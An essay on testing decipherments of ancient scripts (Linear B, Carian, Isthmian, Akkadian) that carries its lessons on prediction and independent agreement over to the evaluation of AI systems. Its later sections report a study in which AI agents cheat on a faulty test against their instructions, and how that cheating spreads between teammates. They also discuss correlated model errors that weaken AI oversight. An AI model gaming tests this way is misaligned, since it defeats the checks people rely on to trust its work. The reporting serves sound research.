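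Ventris called all this a "frivolous digression" and warned that it would probably end in absurdities. The order of events matters because a solver who starts from Greek can adjust the sound values to produce it. Chadwick (1957), in *Minoan Linear B*, insisted that the place names came first and forced Ventris to conclude that the language was Greek. Readers could check this against the twenty sets of working notes, 176 pages in all, that Ventris had sent colleagues between 1950 and 1952 with his mistakes left in. He announced the decipherment on BBC radio on 1 July 1952.

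John Chadwick, a Cambridge philologist, heard the broadcast and expected little. He tried the values on the published tablets and within four days had 23 plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris had missed. Several had forms that philologists had predicted for early Greek without having read a tablet. For example, they had explained the classical plural for "bigger", *meizous*, as a contraction of an older form ending in *-oes*, and the tablets had *me-zo-e*. They also expected the word for "on account of" to contain a *w*, which would give *e-nu-we-ka*, but the scribes wrote *e-ne-ka* every time. Chadwick concluded that either the philologists had been wrong or the *w* had disappeared early for some special reason.

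### The tripod tablet

Carl Blegen, the American who excavated Pylos, had found more tablets in 1952, and in the spring of 1953 he tried Ventris's values on them. In May he sent Ventris a copy of one that listed pots, now known as Ta 641, and asked: "Is coincidence excluded?" These were the words that struck him:

| Word in Ventris's values | Meaning in Greek | What the scribe drew beside it |
|---|---|---|
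| *ti-ri-po-de* | Two tripods | A three-legged cauldron and the numeral 2 |
| *qe-to-ro-we* | With four ears | A pot with four handles |
| *ti-ri-o-we-e*, *ti-ri-jo-we* | With three ears | A pot with three handles |
| *a-no-we* | Without ears | A pot with no handles |

"Ear" was the regular Greek word for a handle. Nobody had predicted that a list of pots would turn up, but Ventris had fixed the sign values before anyone could read it. Blegen could tell from the pictures what the words should mean.

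A rough calculation suggests this was unlikely to happen by luck. Ventris and Chadwick had by then given values to 65 signs, which allowed 65^4, or about 18 million, possible four-sign words. Suppose Blegen would have accepted any of a hundred Greek expressions beside the pot with four handles. A wrong set of values would then have produced one of them about once in 180,000 tries. The real chance was higher, since some signs are much more common than others and Blegen could have been impressed by a match elsewhere on the tablet. But the words for tripods, three handles and no handles also matched, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

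The scribe used *qe-to-ro-we* again beside a second pot with four handles, but the repetition adds no evidence, because any fixed set of sound values would give the same reading both times. The words in the table also use only 13 of the 65 signs, so they support the values of the other 52 only indirectly, through the grid and the method that produced it.

Parts of the tablet did not fit the decipherment. Three jars are labelled *qe-to*, which matched no known Greek word, although a colleague later suggested it was an early form of *pithos*, a storage jar. The scribe also used the form for two vessels where there was only one, which Chadwick attributed to a slip. That explanation is weak, because a solver can always blame the scribe, but the readings of the words for the handles do not depend on it.

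### Beattie's objections

Arthur Beattie, the professor of Greek at Edinburgh who had taught Chadwick at Cambridge, made his case against the decipherment in *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script* (Beattie, 1956). According to Killen and Morpurgo Davies (2002), he argued that the script was inadequate for writing Greek, that some of the supposed Greek words had impossible forms, and that large parts of the texts made no sense.

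The first charge was serious because the spelling rules are loose. The same signs are used for *r* and *l*, and for *k*, *g* and *kh*, and several consonants are dropped at the end of a syllable, so *khalkos*, "bronze", becomes *ka-ko*. Critics counted up to 70 syllables that the sign *ka* might stand for. If every sign had that many, a three-sign word would have 343,000 possible readings (70^3). Chadwick replied that many of these combinations exclude one another and that the result has to be a real word that suits the context.

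A better measure of the danger is the share of random sign strings that spell a Greek word. With 65 signs, there are about 275,000 possible three-sign strings. If the rules allowed 10,000 Greek words to be spelled with three signs, a random string would have about a 4% chance of being one of them, and a list of 500 meaningless strings would contain about 18 Greek words by chance. So Beattie was right to distrust isolated words. The objection is much weaker for a word beside a picture, because only a few meanings would fit.

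Another critic, Young, tried to show the same looseness with a humorous story in which the names of a group of fellows, spelled by Ventris's rules, could all be read as the names of Greek gods. If this had worked, it would have been a control that damaged the case for the decipherment. Palaima (2017) considers the story apocryphal and points out that Young's own name, spelled *do-u-ka-ra jo-u-ka*, can't be read as a god's name, and neither can the names of Beattie and several other sceptics.

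Beattie also asked how anyone could know that Ventris had not used the best Greek words to set the signs' values. Chadwick thought this fair at first sight. He answered that each sign recurs in other words, and a wrong value would spoil those words. By his count, names made up at least 65% of the complete words, which explained why so much of the text had no obvious meaning.

The tripod tablet was a more direct answer, since Ventris could not have used words he had never seen. In 1956 Beattie attributed the match to chance. Two years later he suggested that Ventris had seen the tablet, or a copy of it, and had chosen his values to fit. Blegen replied with dates, which Killen and Morpurgo Davies list. His team had found the tablet in two pieces, on 4 and 10 June 1952. Lime covered both pieces and made them unreadable. They stayed in a locked box until late July, and nobody photographed or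 copied them before 1953.

Ventris and Chadwick finished their first joint article, with its table of values and spelling rules, in November 1952, when there was still no copy for them to see. This is stronger evidence than Ventris's note of 1 June, which came three days before the first piece, because in that note he still couldn't give a Greek value to sign 78, the later *qe*, which begins the word for "four-handled". In 1959 Beattie proposed that Ventris had seen a similar tablet and destroyed it, an accusation that no record of dates can disprove. *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B* (Thompson 2019) confirms that Beattie never accepted the decipherment.

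Another test had already come in 1955, when Chadwick was sorting damaged fragments in the museum at Iraklion and found the missing left end of a well-known tablet with drawings of horses' heads. It supplied the first words of the lines, which read *i-qo* and *o-no*, "horses" and "asses". Decades earlier Arthur Evans, the excavator of Knossos, had read the word beside the smaller heads on the same tablet as *po-lo*. He noticed that this resembled the Greek for "foal", but rejected it because he was sure the language wasn't Greek.

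### Two more tests on new inscriptions

Carian, a language of what is now southwest Turkey, was written in an alphabet with many letters that look Greek. For a long time scholars gave many of these letters their Greek sounds and got names that matched nothing. In the 1980s the Egyptologist John Ray used tombstones in Egypt that gave names in both Egyptian and Carian to work out very different sound values. Ignasi-Javier Adiego and Diether Schürr corrected and extended his system, but some specialists remained unconvinced.

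In 1996 excavators at Kaunos found an inscription in Greek and Carian honouring two Athenians, Nikokles son of Lysikles and Lysikles son of Lysikrates. Read with the new sound values, the Carian text contained *lysiklas* and *lysikratas*, along with a word for "Athenian". The Greek text showed which names to expect, and Blegen had no such text to check against. The find confirmed the main values, with some adjustments for the local form of the alphabet. But matching names checks only the sounds of the letters, and much of the Carian language is still obscure.

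The Isthmian script of southern Mexico, also called Epi-Olmec, shows how messy a failed test can be. In 1993, John Justeson and Terrence Kaufman announced in *Science* that they had deciphered it as an early relative of the Zoquean languages, which people still speak in the region. They relied mainly on one long text on a stone monument from La Mojarra. In *Has Isthmian Writing Been Deciphered?* (2003), Stephen Houston and Michael Coe applied the published sign values to an inscription on the back of a mask that had recently become known. The resulting reading made no sense, and they concluded that the script remained undeciphered.

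Justeson and Kaufman kept their reading. In 1997, they had already reported a test that came out in its favor. A column of signs on the side of the La Mojarra monument had gone unnoticed until after their first paper, and they said they could easily read it with their system.

Both tests were more open to bias than Blegen's. In 1997 the decipherers read the new column themselves and could choose whichever grammar and word meanings suited it. In 2003 two sceptics read the mask, and they had little incentive to keep trying after the first attempt produced nonsense. Blegen was neither Ventris's collaborator nor his opponent, and he needed only a table of sign values and some Greek. In a better test of the Isthmian decipherment, both sides would agree beforehand on who reads the new text, what rules the reader must follow, and what would count as a sensible reading.

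### Does it matter when the evidence arrived?

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether prediction is better evidence for a theory than accommodation, which is building a theory to fit facts already known. William Whewell thought that a theory that predicts new kinds of facts deserves special confidence. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes mainly impress people who don't know much science. John Maynard Keynes took Mill's side in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), arguing that how much evidence supports a hypothesis depends on the content of each, not on which came first.

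In 1988, Patrick Maher gave a well-known example in support of giving successful predictions extra weight. One person correctly calls 99 coin tosses in advance, and another writes down the same 99 results after watching them. Both then predict the hundredth toss. Nearly everyone would trust the first person more, although the two lists are identical, because calling 99 tosses correctly suggests a reliable method. A follower of Keynes can accept this and reply that the successful calls add evidence about the person's method. The timing of the list would then matter only because it helps show how the list was produced.

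Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober made a similar point in 2004 about overfitting, which happens when a flexible theory matches the accidents in the data as well as the pattern. An overfitted theory matches the old data very well but tends to fail on new data. A successful prediction is therefore reassuring when outsiders can't see how much the theorist adjusted the theory to fit the old data. If they can see that, they learn less from the fact that the prediction came before the new data.

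Others, such as John Worrall, ask only whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's physics allows. Einstein's theory of 1915 gave the right amount with nothing adjusted to produce it, and physicists counted this as strong support although the fact was more than fifty years old. On this view, Chadwick's four days with the published tablets were also a real test, insofar as he looked at words Ventris hadn't used.

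Chadwick sounded like Keynes when he replied to Beattie that how Ventris had obtained the values no longer mattered. He could take this position because so many words supported the values by then. In most cases, outsiders need to know about the solver's private adjustments, and nobody has kept notes like Ventris's 176 pages. A prediction with a reliable date makes up for some of the missing record.

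### How much should one success change our minds?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer if we are willing to supply three numbers. Suppose that 5% of readings like this one are true. Suppose also that a particular prediction has a 90% chance of success if the reading is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Then

P(true | success) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.83

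For example, if 50 of 1,000 readings are true, about 45 of those pass the test, along with nine or ten of the 950 false ones. Of the 54 or 55 that pass, about 83% are true.

Suppose that a false reading had 50 independent chances to match, perhaps because the new text has 50 words and the reading's supporters would have counted a match on any of them as a success. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. About 375 false readings now pass along with the 45 true ones, so only 11% of those that pass are true. People who hear about the match but not the other 49 chances will think they are in the first situation.

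The match on the tripod tablet was unlikely enough to occur by chance that it could overcome a lot of doubt. If a wrong set of values had one chance in 180,000 of producing a suitable word for "four-handled", a scholar who had given Ventris one chance in a thousand of being right should have become more than 99% confident in him. Even if a match in any of 50 places would have impressed Blegen as much, that word alone should still have raised the scholar's confidence to about 76%.

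The same arithmetic applies to failures. If a correct decipherment passes such a test nine times in ten, a scholar who gave the Isthmian decipherment even odds should have lowered that confidence to 9% after it failed on the mask. But a short text may contain rare signs or unfamiliar names. If a correct decipherment would fail half the time on a text like this, the scholar's confidence should have fallen only to 34%. The mask is therefore evidence against Justeson and Kaufman's decipherment, but how strong depends on how readable its text would be if they were right, which is one of the things the two sides dispute.

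### Withholding the answer from an AI system

Evidence that is new to an AI system is harder to find than evidence that was new to Ventris. A model was trained on a large part of the internet, often has access to a search engine, and can't reliably trace where an idea came from. Testers have three main options: ask about an unpublished result, ask about a future event, or run an experiment the system has proposed.

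The best-known test on an unpublished result took place in early 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying a family of DNA elements that spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles. They wanted to know how nearly identical elements had ended up in very different species of bacteria. Their experiments showed that the elements make their own shells but borrow tails from various viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so borrowing different tails lets the elements reach different species. Before publishing this, they put the same question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates and ranks research hypotheses, and it answered in two days. *AI Mirrors Experimental Science to Uncover a Novel Mechanism of Gene Transfer Crucial to Bacterial Evolution* (Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) reports that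 the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether the system had access to his computer.

It didn't, but *New Scientist* soon pointed out that the group had published a paper in 2023 describing how these elements steal virus tails to spread, and that the researchers had given the system this paper. Penadés accepted that the pieces were already in print, and said the system's achievement was to put them together.

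Both sides described the same facts but disagreed about how surprising the match was. Suppose we start with a 5% chance that the system can work out unpublished mechanisms. If a system without that ability had only a 1% chance of putting this answer first, the match would raise our estimate to 83%, as before. If the 2023 paper made the answer a natural guess, that chance might be 30%, and the match would raise the estimate only to 14%. It would have been useful to give the same paper and question to several biologists outside the field and count how many suggested new tails. It would also have been useful to run the system without the paper.

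Google's researchers also asked their system for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of its suggestions inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Leakage is less of a worry if nobody had done the experiment before. But many compounds harm cancer cells in a dish, so to judge these results, a reader needs the full list of drugs tested and the success rate for drugs that a specialist would have picked.

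A lost script allows a similar test. Somebody can derive a key from half the inscriptions and then apply it to the other half, but that half may well have been in the model's training data. A newly excavated inscription is a safer test. The solver should deposit the key and its rules with a public timestamp before the excavators release a photograph, and somebody with no stake in the result should use them to read the inscription.

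### Forecasts with a closing date

Forecasts are the cleanest of these tests, because nobody can leak an event that has not happened. Testers sometimes save time by asking a model about past events that took place after its training ended, but then the answers can leak. Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that a search engine restricted to old pages can still let later information through. The choice of questions can also give away answers. If a tester in 2026 uses only questions that are already settled, and one asks whether something will happen before 2040, the answer must be yes, because otherwise the question would still be open.

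AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on such questions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026.

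These results are good evidence that the systems can weigh incomplete information about current events, and it is reasonable to rely on a system with such a record for similar questions.

A good forecasting record is much weaker support for the same system's answers to questions that will never be settled. Forecasting questions have precise wording and a deadline, and there is usually plenty of recent news to draw on. Developers also see the scores and can correct what went wrong. Nobody has scored a system's confidence about the language of the Indus seals, so a system could be wildly overconfident there and still have an excellent record on elections and interest rates.

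Testers could score an AI system on the few questions about undeciphered scripts that do get settled. Before each excavation season, they could ask it which signs will appear together on the next seals and what kinds of objects the signs will appear on, and mix these with questions that no excavation could answer. If the system cannot tell which answers can be checked, its score on the settled questions is better evidence of how carefully it answered the rest.

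Even if every new prediction is correct, a rival explanation may fit the results equally well. For example, a Tamil reading and a Sanskrit reading of the Indus signs might predict exactly the same sequences on the next fifty seals, in which case fifty correct predictions would not help anyone choose between them.

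## When does agreement between separate readers count as evidence?

If several people independently read the same undeciphered text and get the same result, their agreement naturally suggests that they are right. In 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society in London used this idea to test the decipherment of Akkadian, the language of ancient Assyria and Babylonia. Scribes wrote Akkadian in cuneiform, pressing wedge-shaped signs into clay. Most of the credit for the decipherment belonged to Edward Hincks, a clergyman in rural Ireland, and Henry Rawlinson, an army officer who had copied a long trilingual inscription from a cliff at Behistun in Iran.

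Many scholars did not believe the decipherers of cuneiform. *El desciframiento de la escritura cuneiforme* (Torres Torres, 2007) explains that the critics objected to signs with more than one sound value. They thought such signs gave a decipherer far too much freedom, and that the Assyrians themselves could never have read such a script.

### Four sealed translations

In March 1857 William Henry Fox Talbot, an inventor of photography who also studied Assyrian, sent the Society a sealed translation he had made from an advance copy of an inscription of Tiglath-Pileser I, who ruled Assyria around 1100 BC. Rawlinson was going to publish his own translation, and Talbot pointed out that if other scholars endorsed it afterwards, doubters would put this down to Rawlinson's authority, but would find it harder to dismiss a matching translation made beforehand. The Society then asked Rawlinson, Hincks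 and Julius Oppert, a German-born scholar who worked in France, for sealed translations of the same text.

*Comparative Translations*, by Talbot, Hincks and colleagues, later presented the results side by side. Rawlinson translated the whole text and Talbot most of it. Hincks received his copy late and finished 28 of the 54 paragraphs. Oppert worked from his own defective copy and finished 21. The examiners regretted that he wrote in English.

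The Society's examiners only had to compare English texts, so they could judge the outcome without being able to read cuneiform. This makes the method attractive for anyone who has to judge an answer from someone who knows more than they do.

The Dean of St Paul's and the historian George Grote found the coincidences between the translations "very remarkable". All four translators described the same king fighting the same wars and building the same temples, and where their versions differed badly, they had often marked the passage as doubtful. The Egyptologist Gardner Wilkinson thought four translators of an ordinary historical text in Egyptian hieroglyphs would have agreed about as well. H. H. Wilson, the Society's president, concluded that the test had established the values of the signs "almost definitively", though the meaning of many words remained uncertain.

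Anyone can now mark the translations against Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*, a modern online edition of the inscription:

| Modern edition | Rawlinson | Talbot | Hincks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 copper kettles | 180 iron vessels | 180 *shinki* of treasure | 180 loads of wood |
| Ten elephants killed, four captured | Ten buffaloes killed, four captured | Left the animal's name, *amsi*, untranslated | Four elephants killed, four captured |
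| People flew like birds to mountain ledges | Fled like birds to the mountain tops | Fled to a mountain top "like", then a gap | Fled like birds to a valley |
| A land left like ruin mounds after the Deluge | Like heaps of stubble | Like a heap of stubble | Not translated |

The translators got the story right but many of the details wrong. Hincks was right about the elephants, and Rawlinson about how many the king killed.

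### What the agreement showed

Some of the agreement was easy. All three men found 180 objects in the first passage but disagreed about what the objects were. As Wilkinson acknowledged, Assyrian scribes wrote numbers with special signs, so a reader can understand them without knowing the language.

The names were better evidence. One paragraph lists 39 mountains and countries, and Rawlinson, Talbot and Oppert read most of them nearly the same way. Wilson counted at most three real differences. His count was too low, since one mountain appears as Likhanuhi, Tarkanabi and Nukhanabat, and at least four other names differ noticeably. He also admitted that the translators agreed partly because they used sign values that Rawlinson and Hincks had already proposed.

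All three translators read one country's name as Kindari and another's as Pilakinni or Pilakinna. The modern edition has Dardari and Piladarni, because the sign they read as *kin* should be read as *dar*. An examiner would have counted three readings in support of each name, but the translators had almost certainly taken the same wrong value for the sign from the same source.

By contrast, the four translators read the signs for the storm god differently. Rawlinson called him Vul, Talbot Yem, Hincks Iv and Oppert Ao. His name was Adad, so all four were wrong, but comparing their readings made it obvious that there was an error, which it could not do for Kindari.

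The test did answer the critics' main objection, that the multiple sound values let each translator choose whatever suited him. If that had been so, the four would have produced four different stories. Newbold, who read cracks in the ink of the Voynich manuscript as writing, could not get the same story twice. The agreement among the four translations showed that the rules of the decipherment left much less room for choice than the critics had supposed.

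The matching translations did not show that the rules were correct. A rival decipherer named Forster had a completely different system. According to a text published by the Talbot Project, an online edition of Talbot's letters, Forster found only trivial incidents involving architects and workmen where Rawlinson read the names of Darius and Xerxes. If Forster had taught strict rules to three pupils and sealed their translations, the pupils would have agreed with one another about the workmen. The Society compared only people who used Rawlinson and Hincks's system, with no control group using a rival one.

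Torres Torres dates the official acceptance of the decipherment to 29 May 1857, the date of the report by Grote and the Dean. But in that report they expressly declined to judge how the decipherers had found the sign values. The examiners had confirmed that the system was repeatable, and others took this as confirmation that it was true. It was largely true, but the case for it also depended on evidence from outside the test, such as the Behistun inscription.

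### Independence depends on where mistakes come from

Two readers are independent if whatever misleads one is no more likely to mislead the other. They can lose this independence mainly by relying on the same evidence, using the same method, or influencing each other.

The translators of 1857 did best on the last of these, since they worked in different places and sealed their results. Even so, Talbot had earlier exchanged views with other scholars, including Hincks (University of Hamburg, 2015). The translators also shared most of their method and evidence, although Oppert's separate copy offered some protection against mistakes in the British Museum's lithograph, which the other three used.

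Rawlinson and Hincks had worked more independently eleven years earlier on Old Persian, another of the languages at Behistun. Encyclopaedia Iranica recounts that in August 1846 both men wrote to the same official at the Royal Asiatic Society to report that the Old Persian script was syllabic, not alphabetic. Rawlinson was in Baghdad, and letters from there took over a month to reach London. Each man had worked this out for himself, so their agreement was evidence that the discovery was correct, not just that two people could apply it.

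### How many judges are a hundred judges?

If judges give numerical estimates, we can calculate how much their shared mistakes matter. Suppose *n* judges estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. When *r* is 0, knowing one judge's error doesn't help us predict another's, and when *r* is 1, the errors always match.

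If each judge's error has variance *v*, the average of all the estimates has an error variance of

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *m* fully independent judges would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is really worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, 100 judges are worth 100/50.5, or about two, independent judges. A group of any size is worth at most 1/r independent judges.

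| Correlation (r) | 4 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, hiring 96 more judges helps less than finding four whose errors are less correlated. Replacing a good judge with a worse one can even help. Suppose two excellent judges each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The error variance of their average is 0.9. If we replace one with a judge whose error variance is 50% larger but whose errors are uncorrelated with the other judge's, the variance of the average falls to 0.625.

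The formula is exact only under these assumptions, and a translation isn't a number. Nobody can say what r was for the four Assyriologists, but they clearly provided less evidence than four independent readers would have, and on the sign *kin* they provided about as much as one.

### Agreement on a detail

How much agreement counts as evidence also depends on how many wrong answers were possible. Suppose two readers are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They are both right in 36% of cases and both wrong in 16%. If the question has only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are wrong, so the chance that they are right when they agree is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%.

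If there are a hundred equally tempting wrong answers, two mistaken readers will agree only one time in a hundred. The chance that an agreed answer is right therefore rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.0016), or 99.6%, even though the readers are no more accurate than before.

Two translators agreeing that a passage is about a battle is weak evidence, since Assyrian kings wrote about battles constantly. Rawlinson and Hincks both having people flee "like birds" is much stronger evidence, because fugitives might be compared to many things, and Talbot, who didn't know the word, left a gap.

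But Rawlinson and Talbot also agreed that the king had swept a place away like heaps of stubble. This detail is just as specific, but it is wrong. They translated "heaps" correctly, but the word they took for "stubble" refers to the Deluge. Two people are unlikely to invent the same wrong image separately, so they may have got it from an earlier translation or been misled by the same resemblance to a Hebrew word. Agreement on an improbable detail is good evidence of a cause other than luck, but that cause may be a shared mistake.

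Examiners use unusual shared errors to catch cheating. If two students both wrongly write that Napoleon died in 1847, the examiner suspects copying and doesn't become more confident in the date.

### Language models that share their mistakes

Someone can easily ask an AI model the same question a hundred times, but every answer comes from the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training, with the same gaps and errors. If 95 of the answers agree, that can show that they aren't random, but it can't show that the model has learned the right thing.

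Asking models from different companies should help more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random errors.

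This weakens the evidence from agreement. On a question with four options, two independent readers who are each right 60% of the time, and who err at random, can be 87% confident in an answer they agree on. If they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time, this falls to 79%. The true figure would be lower still if the models also tend to go wrong on the same questions. (The 60% is a rate of agreement and not a correlation, so it can't replace r in the formula for the number of judges.)

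Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce matching errors. On Helm, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by only about two percentage points once accuracy was taken into account. Accuracy mattered more, with a predicted rate over 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

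Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that two good models both gave and a faulty answer key marked wrong. This could explain part of the link with accuracy, but it can hardly explain a pair that matches 99.87% of the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They wanted to separate real similarity from the agreement that any two accurate models will show. For example, two independent models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right will agree on 82% of them by chance. Goel and colleagues took the agreement beyond chance and divided it by the most there could be:

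similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of the questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

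Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this correlation was legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

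Kim and colleagues describe a further problem with using a weaker model to check a stronger one. They treated the judge model's own answers as the answer key. A judge used this way accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself. It also rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong, so it underrates models that are more accurate.

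The models in both studies are now old, and current ones may differ. The tests also used questions with known answers, since nobody can otherwise tell which agreements are mistakes. I expect models to be more alike on undeciphered scripts, because they all learned from the same small body of published speculation.

### When agents can see each other's work

Developers increasingly have AI agents work in teams, where each agent can read the others' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this affects their behaviour in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The only way to pass it was to cheat, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

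In one experiment, 7% of agents that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The cheating agents in that experiment all wrote their own code, so someone who looked only at the submissions could have mistaken them for separate solutions, when the agents had got the idea from a teammate.

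Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from influencing other agents. An AI reviewer that checked the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others.

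The agents went wrong in the same way even without contact. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when one sentence in their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated, even though they worked in teams whose shared record was still empty. If a user gives a hundred separate agents the same misleading prompt, hiding their answers from each other won't make those answers independent.

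The effect also varied a good deal between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. These experiments measured whether agents break a known rule, not whether they come to believe a false answer. An agent would probably also adopt a teammate's value for a sign it hadn't read, especially if that value was marked as accepted, but Vaid did not test this.

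### Adding up evidence that overlaps

Someone still has to judge how much evidence a set of partly dependent results provides, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is itself one of the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. They imagine ten research papers by AI agents, each giving some evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If the papers are independent, the risk looks very low, but all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

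Suppose we begin with even odds that the system is dangerous, and each of ten independent papers divides those odds by three. Together, the papers reduce the odds by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049, which leaves a risk of about 0.002%. Now suppose that even after we have read the papers, there is a 10% chance that their shared theory is false and the papers provide no evidence. If so, the risk is still 50%, which makes the overall risk about 5%. This is roughly 3,000 times higher, even though none of the papers contains a mistake in its own experiments.

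Reviewers can find some of the overlaps by checking which papers use the same technique. Bowkis and colleagues list others that are harder to see: the agents' shared training, human reviewers' shared biases, and the assumptions of the field as a whole. They add that results can be dependent as a group even when no two of them depend on each other. For example, suppose separate coin tosses determine whether each of two papers is right, and a third paper is wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong. Any two of the papers look unrelated, so r is 0 and the formula counts three independent judges, even though the third adds no information once we know whether the other two are right.

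An AI agent could pick out the few papers that matter most, but then everything would depend on its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other with diagrams of linked probabilities, as engineers do for safety evidence. They offer an argument rather than an experiment, and propose testing how well AI agents combine forecasts of related events. Debate between models does not solve the problem by itself, because it usually breaks a claim into a chain of deductive steps rather than a set of overlapping probabilities.

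### How to get more independent readers

Keeping readers apart is the easiest improvement, and there is direct evidence that it helps. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. Sealed answers also preserve disagreements, such as the four names for the storm god, that a committee would probably have hidden.

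Open dissent can help when agents have to work together. In the networks of 256 agents, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Warnings were less effective once the record labeled a cheat as accepted. In one team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat had that label, compared with 20% after the same warning when it had no label.

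Using different models is worth trying, but knowing that they come from different companies is a poor guide to whether they make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that even using different architectures may not be enough. It is better to measure how much the models' mistakes overlap on questions with known answers and choose models that fail on different ones. Differences between models may also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially differed more. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after they allowed for the gap in accuracy. They caution that this doesn't prove that the difference caused the improvement.

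Having readers use different evidence and different methods should help most, because it removes the common source of the mistake, but none of these studies measured how much. For a lost script, somebody could give each half of the inscriptions to a different AI system, with no access to the other's work. Each system would submit a sealed table of sign values. If the script had 60 signs and each table assigned the same 60 syllables to them at random, the tables would match on one sign on average, and on five or more only about once in 270 attempts. Fifteen matches would be very unlikely to happen by luck.

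The organisers would have to exclude any value that scholars had already proposed in print, since both systems could have learned it there. They should also let each system choose which language to read the inscriptions in. If both systems must read them as Tamil, they will look for the same common words in the same frequent sign groups, and some of their values will match even if the seal carvers spoke another language.

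## What does it show when a reading makes sense across many texts?

A solver can also test a key without a second reader, by applying it to more texts. If a sign means "king" on one stone, it should mean "king" on the next. Athanasius Kircher, a German Jesuit who published translations of Rome's Egyptian obelisks in the 1650s, did not hold himself to this rule. He believed that hieroglyphs expressed philosophical ideas directly, and each sign suggested many ideas to him. On the obelisk that now stands in Piazza Navona, he took the signs for *autocrator*, a Greek title of the Roman emperors, to mean that Osiris is the source of all fertility and that the holy Mophtha brought this power down from heaven. He read another short group of signs, which means "Osiris says", as a remark about Typhon's treachery and Anubis guarding the moisture of nature.

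Kircher knew a lot about Egypt, and he argued correctly that Coptic, the language of Egyptian Christians, came from ancient Egyptian. But he could give the same sign a different meaning each time he read it, so nothing he read on one obelisk could show that he had misread another.

### Names that share letters

Jean-François Champollion, a French scholar who knew Coptic well, started with royal names, which Egyptian scribes enclosed in an oval ring called a cartouche. The Greek text of the Rosetta Stone showed that one cartouche should contain the name Ptolemy. The Greek inscription on the base of an obelisk from Philae suggested that a cartouche on the obelisk contained the name Cleopatra.

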